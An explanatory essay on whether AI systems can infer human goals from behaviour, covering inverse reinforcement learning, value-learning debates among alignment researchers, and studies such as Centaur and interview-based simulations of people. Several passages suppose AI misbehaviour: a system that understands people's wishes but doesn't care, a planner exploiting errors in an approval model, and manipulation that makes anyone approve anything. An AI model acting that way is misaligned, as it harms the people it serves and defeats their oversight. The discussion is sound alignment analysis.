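# Can an AI learn human goals from behaviour, and is that easier than building nanotechnology?

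## What would it mean to learn a person's goals from behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does or says. It matters in artificial intelligence because anyone who builds a machine to serve people has to give it an account of what those people want. Writing that account by hand tends to go badly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that even small errors in such an account can lead to bad results. The alternative is to have a learning system infer the account from behaviour data, which are records of what people do, choose, say and write, and in what situations. Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable system to manage this, since people are part of the world it learns about. Others think that no amount of behaviour data is enough to determine a person's goals. Researchers also disagree about whether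 learning human goals would be easier than a hard technical feat. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes at the same kiosk on nine mornings out of ten, but tells her friends and her doctor that she wants to quit. A learning system has the till records and her messages. The claim that the system will "learn what she wants" could mean any of three things.

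Learning a person's goals could mean learning to predict what they do. A system could forecast that a smoker will buy a packet of cigarettes tomorrow at about ten past eight without determining whether she wants them. Her talk of quitting is behaviour too, so a good predictor will forecast both that she buys cigarettes in the morning and that she resolves to quit over dinner.

Identifying her goal is different from predicting what she will do. Perhaps she wants to smoke, and talks about quitting because her friends expect it. Or perhaps she wants to quit but keeps giving in to the craving. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for tomorrow morning, but what would help her depends on which is true. Another hundred mornings of till records would improve the prediction but might not show which explanation is right.

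Learning a person's goal also doesn't guarantee that a system will help her achieve it. The system could understand her goal correctly and do nothing with it, or use it against her. A tobacco company that knew she sincerely wanted to quit smoking, and knew when her resolve was weakest, could send her a discount voucher at that hour.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a hopeful plan in which an AI observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking clarifying questions along the way. His list doesn't include predicting behaviour, which should be treated separately because it is the achievement that machine learning can most easily score. For example, a shop's sales records can show whether a system correctly predicted a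 shopper's next purchase, but not whether it correctly inferred what she wanted.

### Terms and symbols

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The smoker's policy covers far more than her record does. It includes what she would do in situations the till never recorded, such as if the kiosk closed or a packet cost ten times as much.

A *reward function* scores states or outcomes by how much an agent wants them. It represents a goal formally, but using one does not assume that the agent has such numbers in her head. Some writers call it a utility function. Shah treats the terms as interchangeable as long as the function can depend on history. This matters for the smoker because "a third day without a cigarette" is a fact about her past as well as her present.

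A *planner* is the process, good or bad, that turns a person's goals and beliefs into actions. It can include habit and craving as well as deliberation. In a model of a person, the *error model* is the part that describes how their actions differ from those that would best serve their goals.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the smoker's case |
|---|---|---|
| s | state: the situation at one moment | ten past eight, at the kiosk, no cigarette since last night |
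| a | action | buy, or walk on |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | transition probability: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ | the chance that walking on leads to a bad-tempered morning |
| π(a \| s) | policy: the probability of action a in state s | 0.9 for buying |
| R(s) | reward: how much the agent wants state s | in dispute |
| γ | discount factor, between 0 and 1: how much later rewards count | how much next year weighs against this morning |
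| p | planner: takes a reward function, returns a policy | deliberation, habit, craving |

The discount factor needs an example. An agent who passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose buying a packet gives the smoker 1 unit of reward today and takes away 0.2 units on every later day, while walking on gives her 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted later losses add up to 1.8, so buying is worth −0.8 and she should walk on. With γ = 0.5, they add up to only 0.2, so buying is worth 0.8 and she should buy. Her likes and dislikes are the same in both cases, so an observer who wants to infer her rewards from her purchases has to know, or guess, how heavily she weighs the future.

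If we hold a person's beliefs fixed, her planner p turns her reward function R into her policy π, which we can write as π = p(R). An observer sees samples of π but not p or R.

A very simple error model shows why that matters. Suppose that each morning she acts in line with her goal with probability 1 − ε and against it with probability ε. If she makes the purchase on nine mornings in ten, then ε is 0.1 if her goal is to smoke and 0.9 if her goal is to quit. Both combinations of goal and error rate give tomorrow's purchase a probability of 0.9, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between them. An error rate of 0.9 would be implausible for a typist, but it is not obviously wrong for someone with an addiction. Arguing for it requires knowledge about addiction that the purchase records don't contain.

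### Two kinds of learning

Supervised learning is the simplest way to estimate a policy from records. Engineers give a program many pairs of an input and the right output, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. The program contains a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure measures the difference between the program's output and the recorded one, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The engineers then test the program on pairs that they kept out of training. With behaviour data, the input is a situation and the output is what the person did in it, so the trained program is an estimate of π. The procedure doesn't use a reward function. If the engineers then let the program act as it predicts the person would, it imitates the person, so a program trained on the smoker's behaviour buys cigarettes.

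Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The designer supplies the reward function, and the program searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible, through trial and error or by calculation. In a video game the reward can simply be the score. Three lines state what the program is looking for:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

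best action in s = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It is the average, over the states that might come next, of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing from that state. V(s) is the value of being in s for an agent that picks the best action. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, and a program can solve for both by starting from rough guesses and correcting them repeatedly until they agree.

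Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods do the reverse, inferring the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator. The advantage over plain imitation is that a machine with the demonstrator's goal and a better planner could achieve that goal better than the demonstrator does.

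### Where the question comes from

Much of the argument goes back to an April 2015 thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) discussed the hypothesis that a given task and a given kind of data have an optimal organisation which good learners will tend to find, so that an AI and a human might arrive at similar concepts. A commenter named Houshalter agreed that an AI should be able to learn what people mean, but saw a different problem: "The AI understands what you mean, it just doesn't care." Jacob Cannell replied that the machine's utility function could be defined indirectly, as whatever function best explains human actions inside a larger model trained on human behaviour. He argued that people reveal their preferences in the consequences of their decisions, and that a powerful enough inference engine with suitable data could recover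 them. Christiano disputed this with what he called the easy goal inference problem. He asked whether someone with unlimited time, who knew exactly what a human would do in every possible situation, could work out which outcomes were good and which were bad. He had seen no meaningful progress on this problem.

Cannell and Christiano disagreed less about predicting a person's decisions than about extracting the person's values. Cannell reckoned that with unlimited computation one could specify the prediction task in a line or two of code, and that extracting a separate utility function might take a few hundred, most of them describing the structure imposed on the model. Christiano accepted that the result would predict human behaviour well, but denied that the component labelled "utility function" would contain what the human valued. Cannell preferred to judge by results, and in the same thread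 he suggested recording experts playing Atari games, hiding the score, and having an IRL system infer it. A program that merely copied the experts would repeat their mistakes and get no better than they were, while one that recovered the score could surpass them. Christiano agreed that this could probably work for Atari, though a game has a score to find.

### Narrow and ambitious goals

How far the Atari case carries over depends on how much "what a person wants" includes. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, the machine learns the subgoals that someone is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise. At the ambitious end, it learns what the person wants over the very long term, well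 enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. It might pursue quite different subgoals from theirs over months and years because it judges that these serve their real aims better.

In the narrow case, the smoker asks an assistant to find a pharmacy that sells nicotine patches and opens before nine. In the ambitious case, the assistant has to learn whether, after thinking it all through, she would rather have the cigarettes or the extra years of life, and how she would weigh her own pleasure against her children's worry.

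A system might well handle the pharmacy case and fail at the rest. Christiano points out that the ambitious version needs people's preferences in exactly the areas where they are unsure and give inconsistent answers to simple questions. He doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases. Readers discussing Shah's post added that a person's considered goals may depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. If so, "what she would want on reflection" has several possible answers, and no amount of data would reduce them to one.

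Unfamiliar situations make the problem harder. Under Sotala's post, a commenter called orthonormal worried about things that only nanotechnology would make possible, or ways of manipulating minds that no human can conceive of, rather than kinds of suffering people already understand. In those unfamiliar cases, the AI would have enormous freedom in how to extend the word "good". Sotala replied that if present human values really do leave such cases open, then a wide range of answers is equally good by definition. That is fair, but it helps only if the AI can tell which cases human values leave open and which they settle, even though nobody has yet spelled out the answer.

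A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, but narrow learning would leave that ability unused if it confined the machine to fixing recognisable slips. Christiano nonetheless thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to, because people's everyday subgoals include staying in control of the machines they use, gaining resources, and understanding better what they want. A machine that served those goals well would leave people in a good position to answer the larger questions themselves. He adds that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems is not yet well understood.

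Shah distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning a little differently. He defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which the AI then maximises to do better for people than they could do for themselves. In *What is narrow value learning?* he defines the narrow kind by its results, as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. He gives imitation as its simplest form. A system can meet this definition without representing anyone's goals, by predicting what a competent person would do and doing that. This may be nearly all a user wants when booking appointments, but it doesn't help the smoker at the kiosk.

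## Is predicting human behaviour an ordinary learning problem?

An assistant that books appointments by predicting what a competent person would do is only as good as its predictions. A short argument concludes that those predictions can become good without any special insight into people:

1. Records of what people do are data, just as records of rainfall are.
2. A general learning method, with enough data and computation, will pick up any regularity that the data contain.
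3. Anyone can score a prediction by comparing it with what happened next, so a training procedure always has something definite to improve.
4. Predicting people therefore takes data and computation, but no method designed specially for people.

The third premise holds even for somebody as divided as the smoker. A standard penalty for a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits. If a forecaster gives the smoker a 0.9 probability of buying, the penalty is 0.15 bits on a morning when she buys and 3.3 bits on a morning when she walks on. If she does buy nine times in ten, the penalty averages 0.47 bits a morning, compared with 1 bit for someone who always guesses 0.5. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, and about whether there could ever be "enough data" on some of the things people might do.

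### The ideal predictor

The exact version of the second premise starts from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of weighted hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. It then forecasts by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Suppose one hypothesis says the smoker buys with probability 0.9 each morning, and the other says she decides by tossing a fair coin. The coin hypothesis is simpler, so the learner gives it twice the starting weight. After ten mornings with nine purchases, the 0.9 hypothesis has about 20 times the weight of the coin hypothesis, and the learner gives a probability of 0.88 that she will buy tomorrow.

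In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed doing this with every computer program that assigns probabilities to records. This is Solomonoff induction. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The predictor gives a whole record x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), summed over all programs q

where q(x) is the probability that q gives to x. Now suppose that the process really producing the record, μ, is itself one of these programs and is K bits long. It is then one of the terms in the sum. No term is negative, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K) μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

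−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

The left side is the predictor's total penalty under the scoring rule above. However long the record gets, the predictor loses at most K bits more than a forecaster who knew the true process from the start. The proof doesn't depend on what the record describes, so the guarantee applies to human behaviour as it does to rainfall, provided that the behaviour comes from a computable process.

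This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If K is a million bits, the excess averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per forecast over ten billion forecasts. Over a thousand forecasts the bound is useless, because guessing blindly between two options loses only one bit per forecast. The bound also doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is good. Giving one chance in a thousand to something that then happens adds about ten bits, so a million bits allows a hundred thousand such errors, and they could all fall on the forecasts that matter most. The bound also covers only the situations that actually occur. Two programs that agree about all of those and disagree about all others get the same score, and only the initial preference for short programs separates them. Finally, nobody can run this predictor, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an answer.

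Cannell had this ideal in mind in Sotala's thread when he said the prediction task would take a line or two of code. The code only has to state the supervised learning objective and can leave the inside of the model unconstrained. He expected the best programs to contain parts that efficiently approximate human thought. He called the set-up a thought experiment and remarked that unlimited inference would amount to creating entire multiverses just to solve one problem. The length of the code is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, just as perfect chess takes only a few lines to specify as a search through every continuation for the best one.

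Houshalter objected that Bayesian inference can only learn something if the right kind of model is among its hypotheses. Real machines can't search efficiently through all programs, so they use much more restricted families of models, and every such family does badly on some problems. With that correction, the second premise becomes that a learner will pick up any regularity that its models can express and its training procedure can find. This is still a strong claim, but no theorem shows that it covers human behaviour.

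### Cheap approximations

Cannell cited humans as evidence that machines with limited computation could model human preferences. He noted that people seem fairly capable of modelling one another's preferences using approximations that need little computation. A waiter, for example, can tell that a customer is about to complain without simulating the customer's brain.

The waiter may have a mental ability that a machine lacks. Sotala thought that people have a specialised capacity for reasoning about other people, and that autism impairs it to varying degrees. Cannell preferred the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, on which the cortex starts out with largely random connections and learns everything from vision to physics in the same way. He noted that the first visual area of the brain and the first layer of many machine vision systems develop similar edge-detecting filters. In his view,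 people learn social skills through the same general process, and built-in modules make up only a tiny part of the brain's circuitry. Sotala replied that evolution would still have tuned the settings of a general algorithm for the tasks that mattered most to our ancestors.

Even if Sotala is right, the main consequence for machines is that they need more examples than a child, who inherits a head start in reading faces. But a machine can learn from the records of millions of people. People can also predict others by asking themselves "what would I do?", while a machine has to learn the answer by observing people.

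### A record of people objecting

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued that the available records are unusually informative. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of information about human actions and attitudes to those actions, such as "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he said that most of what we write about is "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it."

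An action paired with the reaction to it is a labelled example for a learning system. A shop's sales records show only that someone bought cigarettes, whereas a novel about a theft also describes the neighbours' anger, the thief's excuses, and which excuses the neighbours accepted. A system trained on enough writing of this kind could learn to predict objections as well as actions.

The written record has gaps, though. Russell himself warned that books are very biased evidence, since they tend to be about kings, princes and elite white men. Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted. In one of Russell's examples, a household robot has hungry children to feed and an empty fridge, so it cooks the family cat. Cookery books rarely warn against this, so the robot would have to infer that it's wrong from other writing about pets. Russell expects manufacturers to work to prevent such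 failures, because he thinks one such incident would end the domestic robot industry. That incentive is much weaker for failures that customers wouldn't notice.

### Hidden motives and long thoughts

Predicting people differs from predicting rain in that people conceal their motives. Russell mentions a passport official who takes bribes because he needs to feed his family and send his children to school. Someone watching his desk sees only the bribes. But learning systems can often infer an unrecorded cause from its effects. An official who needs school fees may take more bribes at the start of term, while one with gambling debts may take more after a bad day at the races. If a motive has had no effect in any recorded situation, missing it doesn't make predictions about those situations less accurate. For prediction, a well-hidden motive is therefore mainly a problem in unfamiliar situations,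 such as after the government abolishes school fees. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know the official's goal, which good predictions alone may not reveal.

If a judge thinks about a case for six months, predicting her verdict might take as much computation as her thinking did. Often, though, a forecaster can take a shortcut. Russell told Quanta Magazine that a person performs roughly 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and about 1.3 billion just in travelling to a conference to give a talk. The traveller thinks "I'll book a flight, and when I land I'll take a taxi" rather than planning each action, and a forecaster can reason at the same level. Where a question has a right answer, such as an accountant's total, the forecaster can also work it out and predict that a competent person will reach it.

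These shortcuts fail when people make mistakes, or when the question has no answer to look up. Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who played a losing move against a machine even though he didn't want to lose. Russell argues that understanding the move requires a very complicated model of human cognition, one that includes its computational limits. The smoker's considered view about trading pleasure for years of life may be even harder to predict, because it could depend on which thoughts occur to her and in what order. A forecaster can follow her thinking step by step, or give a probability and accept some error. Following it closely raises another problem, because, as Cannell observed in Sotala's thread, sufficiently complex models of people might eventually become equivalent to simulated humans, whom their makers would then have to worry about.

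### Forecasts that people hear

People can also find out what someone has predicted about them and change their behaviour. Suppose an app tells the smoker each morning the probability p that she will buy cigarettes. High numbers annoy her and make her less likely to buy, so her actual probability of buying is 0.9 − 0.5p. If the app announces 0.9, she buys with probability 0.45, so hearing the forecast makes it wrong. A forecast of 0.6 would be right, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Whenever her probability of buying changes smoothly with the number announced, there is at least one forecast that is still correct after she hears it.

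A sufficiently contrary smoker could buy cigarettes whenever the app announces a probability below one half, and walk on otherwise. No announcement would then be correct, although the app could privately predict with certainty how she would react to any number it announced. The guarantee for Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't cover someone who reacts to that predictor's own forecasts, because those forecasts are uncomputable and so, in general, no program on its list can reproduce that person's responses.

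A suggestible smoker is more of a problem than a contrary one. Suppose a high forecast demoralises her and a low one encourages her, so that announcing 0.9 makes her buy with probability 0.9 and announcing 0.1 makes her buy with probability 0.1. Both forecasts are accurate and earn the same average score under the scoring rule above, but she has good reason to prefer the second. Because the forecast influences what she does, a system that aims only at accuracy has no basis for choosing the one that helps her.

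### Unfamiliar situations

Records of past human behaviour don't cover situations that have never arisen. In *Magical Categories*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with a story that he couldn't trace and that may not be true. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classifies all the photographs they kept out of training, but does no better than chance in the army's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the researchers' photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all their photographs of empty forest on sunny days.

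He supports the story with a calculation. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "contains a tank" sorts those images into yes and no, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to do that. Any set of examples people could gather would fit an astronomical number of concepts equally well. The learner's built-in preferences among concepts, which researchers call its inductive bias, determine which one it learns.

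Yudkowsky was attacking a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then to value it. A powerful machine might count a molecule-sized smiley face as a smile, since nothing in its training examples rules that out. Yudkowsky also discusses Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. He argues that a machine could never learn from pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder. No Greek was ever in her condition, so the considerations it raises would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

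That is convincing for pictures, but behaviour data contain much more. Greek writers left arguments about death, medicine and duties to the helpless, and showed how people argue when their old rules don't cover a new case. A good predictor might use this to forecast what Athenians would say about a person kept alive by a machine, perhaps including, correctly, that they would disagree with each other. It is an open question how far beyond the recorded cases such forecasts can go.

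In their own thread, Sotala restated orthonormal's worry about nanotechnology and the manipulation of minds in terms of dimensions. Suppose an AI's concepts have N dimensions, and it then discovers another that people can't picture. It could find something that meets all the old criteria for "good" but that people would reject if they understood the new dimension. orthonormal expected a huge number of such dimensions and thought that letting the AI make its best guess across all of them would almost surely lead to disaster. A way of choosing models that excludes strange edge cases might help, but orthonormal had not seen one.

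Sotala suggested that the AI should judge a new situation in light of the old values. A post on the blog xuenay gives the example of land ownership, which had to stop extending indefinitely upwards when aircraft arrived. The new limit took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A predictor that understood why people cared about owning land could plausibly have predicted that compromise. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, draws a comparison with the concept of energy, which changed with relativity but is clearly continuous with the earlier concept. However, no experiment will show whether someone has extended "murder" correctly, in the way that experiments could test physicists' new concept of energy.

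Sotala had only low confidence that a machine would extend human concepts as humans do. He thought this might require a very human-like design, perhaps even a humanoid body. His fallback was that many answers are equally good where present values leave a case open. That is plausible for many new gadgets, but not for manipulation. If a technique could make anyone approve of anything, the prediction "they will approve" would always be correct, but the people it threatens already care whether it is used on them.

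Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, feared that an AI could do well on all its tests, including simulations, and later decide with misplaced confidence that some novel state of the world was highly desirable. Cannell replied that this was "just failure to generalize or overfitting", which much of machine learning is about avoiding. He added that future systems would keep learning after release, and that today's world would already look exotic to our recent ancestors.

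Cannell names the problem correctly, but a test on held-out data detects such a failure only if those data resemble what comes later. He conceded this elsewhere in Sotala's thread, writing that the most important training data would cover hypothetical future situations and that he didn't yet see how to handle that. Nobody could run tests on those situations, although they are the ones most worth testing.

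### Christiano and Yudkowsky, March 2016

On Arbital, a website for explanatory articles and discussion, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about what to do in this position. Christiano defended an approach in which the AI judges each step by whether the user would approve of it. If a user says "paint all the cars pink", the AI treats this as evidence about which steps the user would endorse, and considers the user's dislike of drastic side effects as well as the goal of getting the cars painted. Yudkowsky had a list of problems for such a system, and Christiano wanted to deal with almost all of them through learning. For example, the AI would learn to avoid plans with huge side effects because people would reject them. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that this would be hard to learn, and that researchers should therefore solve the problems themselves to be sure.

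Christiano gave several reasons for starting with learning. Once researchers frame these problems as parts of a learning problem, they can test which parts are hard. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about which parts those were, but hoped they could agree that the question was empirical. This framing also turns vague philosophical issues into precise technical ones, such as how to get a higher reward in a particular training environment. Later researchers will have better learning systems, so he thought people working now should focus on whatever learning can't solve. Hand-coding also has a poor record compared with learning. Researchers once built in probabilistic reasoning by hand, but even that now looked to him like something machines should learn. He complained that Yudkowsky tended to concede that a problem was in some sense "just" a prediction problem, then insist that solving it would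 require understanding something further.

Yudkowsky (2016), replying on 16 March, worried more about when the evidence would come in than about whether the question was empirical. In one scenario he imagined, simple learning systems behave badly and Christiano answers that more predictive power would fix the problem. Even if that were right, Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last until systems had that power. In another, small models seem to learn a concept perfectly, and Yudkowsky objects that the test problems were the same kind as the training problems. Christiano answers that a superhuman system could generalise across greater differences, and Yudkowsky replies that everything depends on this assumption and nobody has tested it. On hand-coding, he allowed that they might disagree about the role of theory in machine learning. He suspected they also disagreed about policy, namely how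 likely we are to "die like squirrels" if we rely on a system whose workings we don't understand even abstractly. He wasn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

Christiano's point about hand-coding has held up well, since today's language systems learned from text much of what earlier programmers tried to write down as rules. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint about tests that resemble the training. Researchers could partly address it by training a system only on text written before 1950, say, and asking it how people would come to judge organ transplants or surveillance cameras. A good result would be real evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky could still reply that people made those adjustments themselves, at their own pace, and that predicting how they would judge a machine's plans that no human can follow requires a much bigger jump.

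### Predicting approval

The most developed proposal for using such predictions is in K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, who is better known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, proposes that developers train models on text, video and crowd-sourced challenges to predict human approval and disapproval. Other systems would then use these models as a starting point for working out what a task requires and which side effects to avoid.

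In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that such a model would take a description of a situation or an action and predict whether people would care about it. If they would, it would also predict whether they would widely agree that the result was bad, widely agree that it was good, or be strongly divided. The model would take no action itself, but a planning system could consult it. Drexler credits Russell with observing that machines can learn from reading, and adds that they can also watch video and question many people at once over the internet. He thinks we are very unlikely to get high-level AI without predictors like these, if only because people want them to "sell you products or brainwash you in politics".

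This plan needs much less than a full account of human goals. The question "Would people object to this?" has a checkable answer, at least for things people have already encountered, so it fits Christiano's programme well. The answer depends on what the description includes. People who approve of "a cheap new pesticide" may change their minds once they learn that it harms bees. A planner that searches hard for high predicted approval may also select plans whose approval the model overestimates, which makes small errors more harmful than they look.

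Drexler would have the system ask for human advice when it predicts that people would care about something but can't predict whether they would approve. He expects even an imperfect model to be better at predicting whether people would care than whether they would approve. Wei Dai had raised a problem with asking in Sotala's thread three years before Drexler's talk. A machine that thinks much faster than people would lose a great deal of time waiting for their answers, and developers willing to have it ask less often could gain an advantage. Drexler's answer is that when many copies of a system pool their experience, one person's correction serves all of them, so each user has to give fewer corrections. That should work for common requests, but few earlier corrections will apply to a plan that nobody has seen before. The system also won't ask about such a plan if the model fails to predict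 that people would care about it.

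## How well do current systems predict what people do?

If predicting people is an ordinary learning problem, a general learner should get better at it as it sees more of what people do. Researchers have tested this mainly with large language models, programs trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The results vary widely with what the models have to predict.

A system could forecast a group's average behaviour almost perfectly and still do badly at forecasting what individuals will do, forecasting responses to new kinds of policy, or inferring people's goals. To forecast how many smokers will try to quit after a tax rise, it has to predict their average behaviour. To forecast whether a particular smoker will try, it also has to capture how she differs from other smokers. If the government does something that no country has done before, the system has no records of earlier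 attempts to use for either forecast. Whether she wants to quit is a separate question, about the goal behind her purchases.

### Centaur

Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), is the broadest attempt to predict choices in psychology experiments. They gathered the records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. According to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre behind the project, the behaviour covered includes risk-taking, reward learning and moral dilemmas. The team rewrote every session as plain text, with the instructions and what the participant saw and chose, and named the collection Psych-101.

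They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means they continued training the finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The training penalised the model only for errors on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so it learned to predict choices rather than to write instructions.

For the main test, the team left one participant in ten out of the training data and scored Centaur's predictions of those participants' choices with the logarithmic penalty described in the previous section. Centaur's penalty averaged about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for Llama without the extra training and 0.81 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in almost every experiment.

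The team also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from those in Psych-101. One Psych-101 experiment has participants choose between spaceships that fly to different planets, and the altered version replaces the spaceships with flying carpets. A second test offered participants three slot machines, while the comparable training tasks had only two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which Psych-101 doesn't contain. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did in all three tests.

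These results support the claim that a general method can learn human behaviour without a built-in theory of people. They are less informative about individuals. Psych-101 doesn't include participants' ages, personalities or incomes, so Centaur can learn how someone differs from others only from what that person did earlier in the session. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset leans heavily towards people in rich Western countries and leaves out any experiment that they couldn't express in words.

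### What Centaur's critics dispute

Because Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices, it could forecast well without relying much on the task description. Someone who has pressed the left button six times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the instructions were. To test this, Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University in 2025 deleted the instructions from several of Centaur's tasks, or replaced them with an order to give one fixed answer every time. Centaur's forecasts got worse, so it does use the instructions to some extent. But on some tasks they were still better than those of the psychologists' models, even though a system that followed the new order would have stopped forecasting the original choices.

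A shortcut like this does no harm while people keep behaving as they did in the records, but it fails when the situation changes and the old pattern no longer holds, as happened with the tank detector that had learned to recognise cloudy weather. The flying carpets and the third slot machine give some protection against this, but they are small changes.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the larger claim that Centaur is a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Centaur's makers argue that a model which reproduces human behaviour probably shares something with the processes that produce it. That inference is weak, since a printed tide table forecasts high water to the minute without containing anything like the moon's gravity. The brain-scan evidence that Centaur resembles human cognition more deeply is also thin. When five people read sentences in a scanner, Centaur's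 internal states predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did, but the correlation was only 0.007 higher.

Binz and colleagues partly concede the point, describing the next step as turning Centaur into a theory. They also show how a predictor can help someone find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of participants' behaviour from the records. According to this description, participants picked the product with more positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the best expert. The team turned this rule into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5,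 where lower is better, so the rule missed something predictable in participants' choices.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. In all of them, participants had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Replacing the strict two-step rule with a weighted mixture of both considerations lowered the score to 71.7, level with Centaur's, and a person can read the resulting model.

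That is an advance from prediction to explanation, but it explains how participants used the ratings, not what they wanted. Participants were told to pick the better product, so their goal was already set, whereas nobody has set the smoker such a task.

### Simulating named people

To test whether a model can capture differences between people, researchers need information about each person and must compare the model's answers with that person's own. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, race, region, education and politics. An automated interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The questions began with the participant's life story and moved on to current affairs. The team then gave a language model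 each participant's full transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

The participants and their simulations answered the same questions, including the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. In the 2024 version the team scored 177 of its questions. The simulations matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time. Two weeks later the participants answered again, and they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives the number that most reports of the study quote:

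normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

Dividing corrects for mismatches that aren't the simulation's fault. If a man says in March that he trusts his neighbours and in April that he doesn't, one fixed answer can't match both. A raw score would be lower because he changed his answer, and would make people with settled opinions look easier to simulate than they are.

A forecaster can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them, so 0.85 doesn't mean "85% of what anyone could predict". Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes with probability 0.9 each morning, independently of the day before. Her choices on two mornings match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A forecaster who always says "she'll buy" is right 90% of the time, so the normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10, even though the rule requires no insight into her.

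Dividing also makes weak predictors look strong. In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, using 150 survey questions and a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They reported how accurate it would be to predict that everybody gives the most common answer to each question. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Answers matched | Divided by participants' own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
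|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The right-hand column shows how much each method closes the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. Knowing someone's demographic details closes almost none of the gap, while a two-hour interview closes half. Half is a fairer description of the interview simulations than 0.87, and it is still impressive, since the interviewer didn't ask the survey's questions.

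### Where the individual detail comes from

A simulation could score well by imitating a typical American, so Park and colleagues checked for that too. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation's answers with those of the real person and those of a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations built from demographic facts matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Simulations built from interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Simulations built from a short self-description tended to give answers closer to what the person's age, sex, race and politics would suggest than to what the person said.

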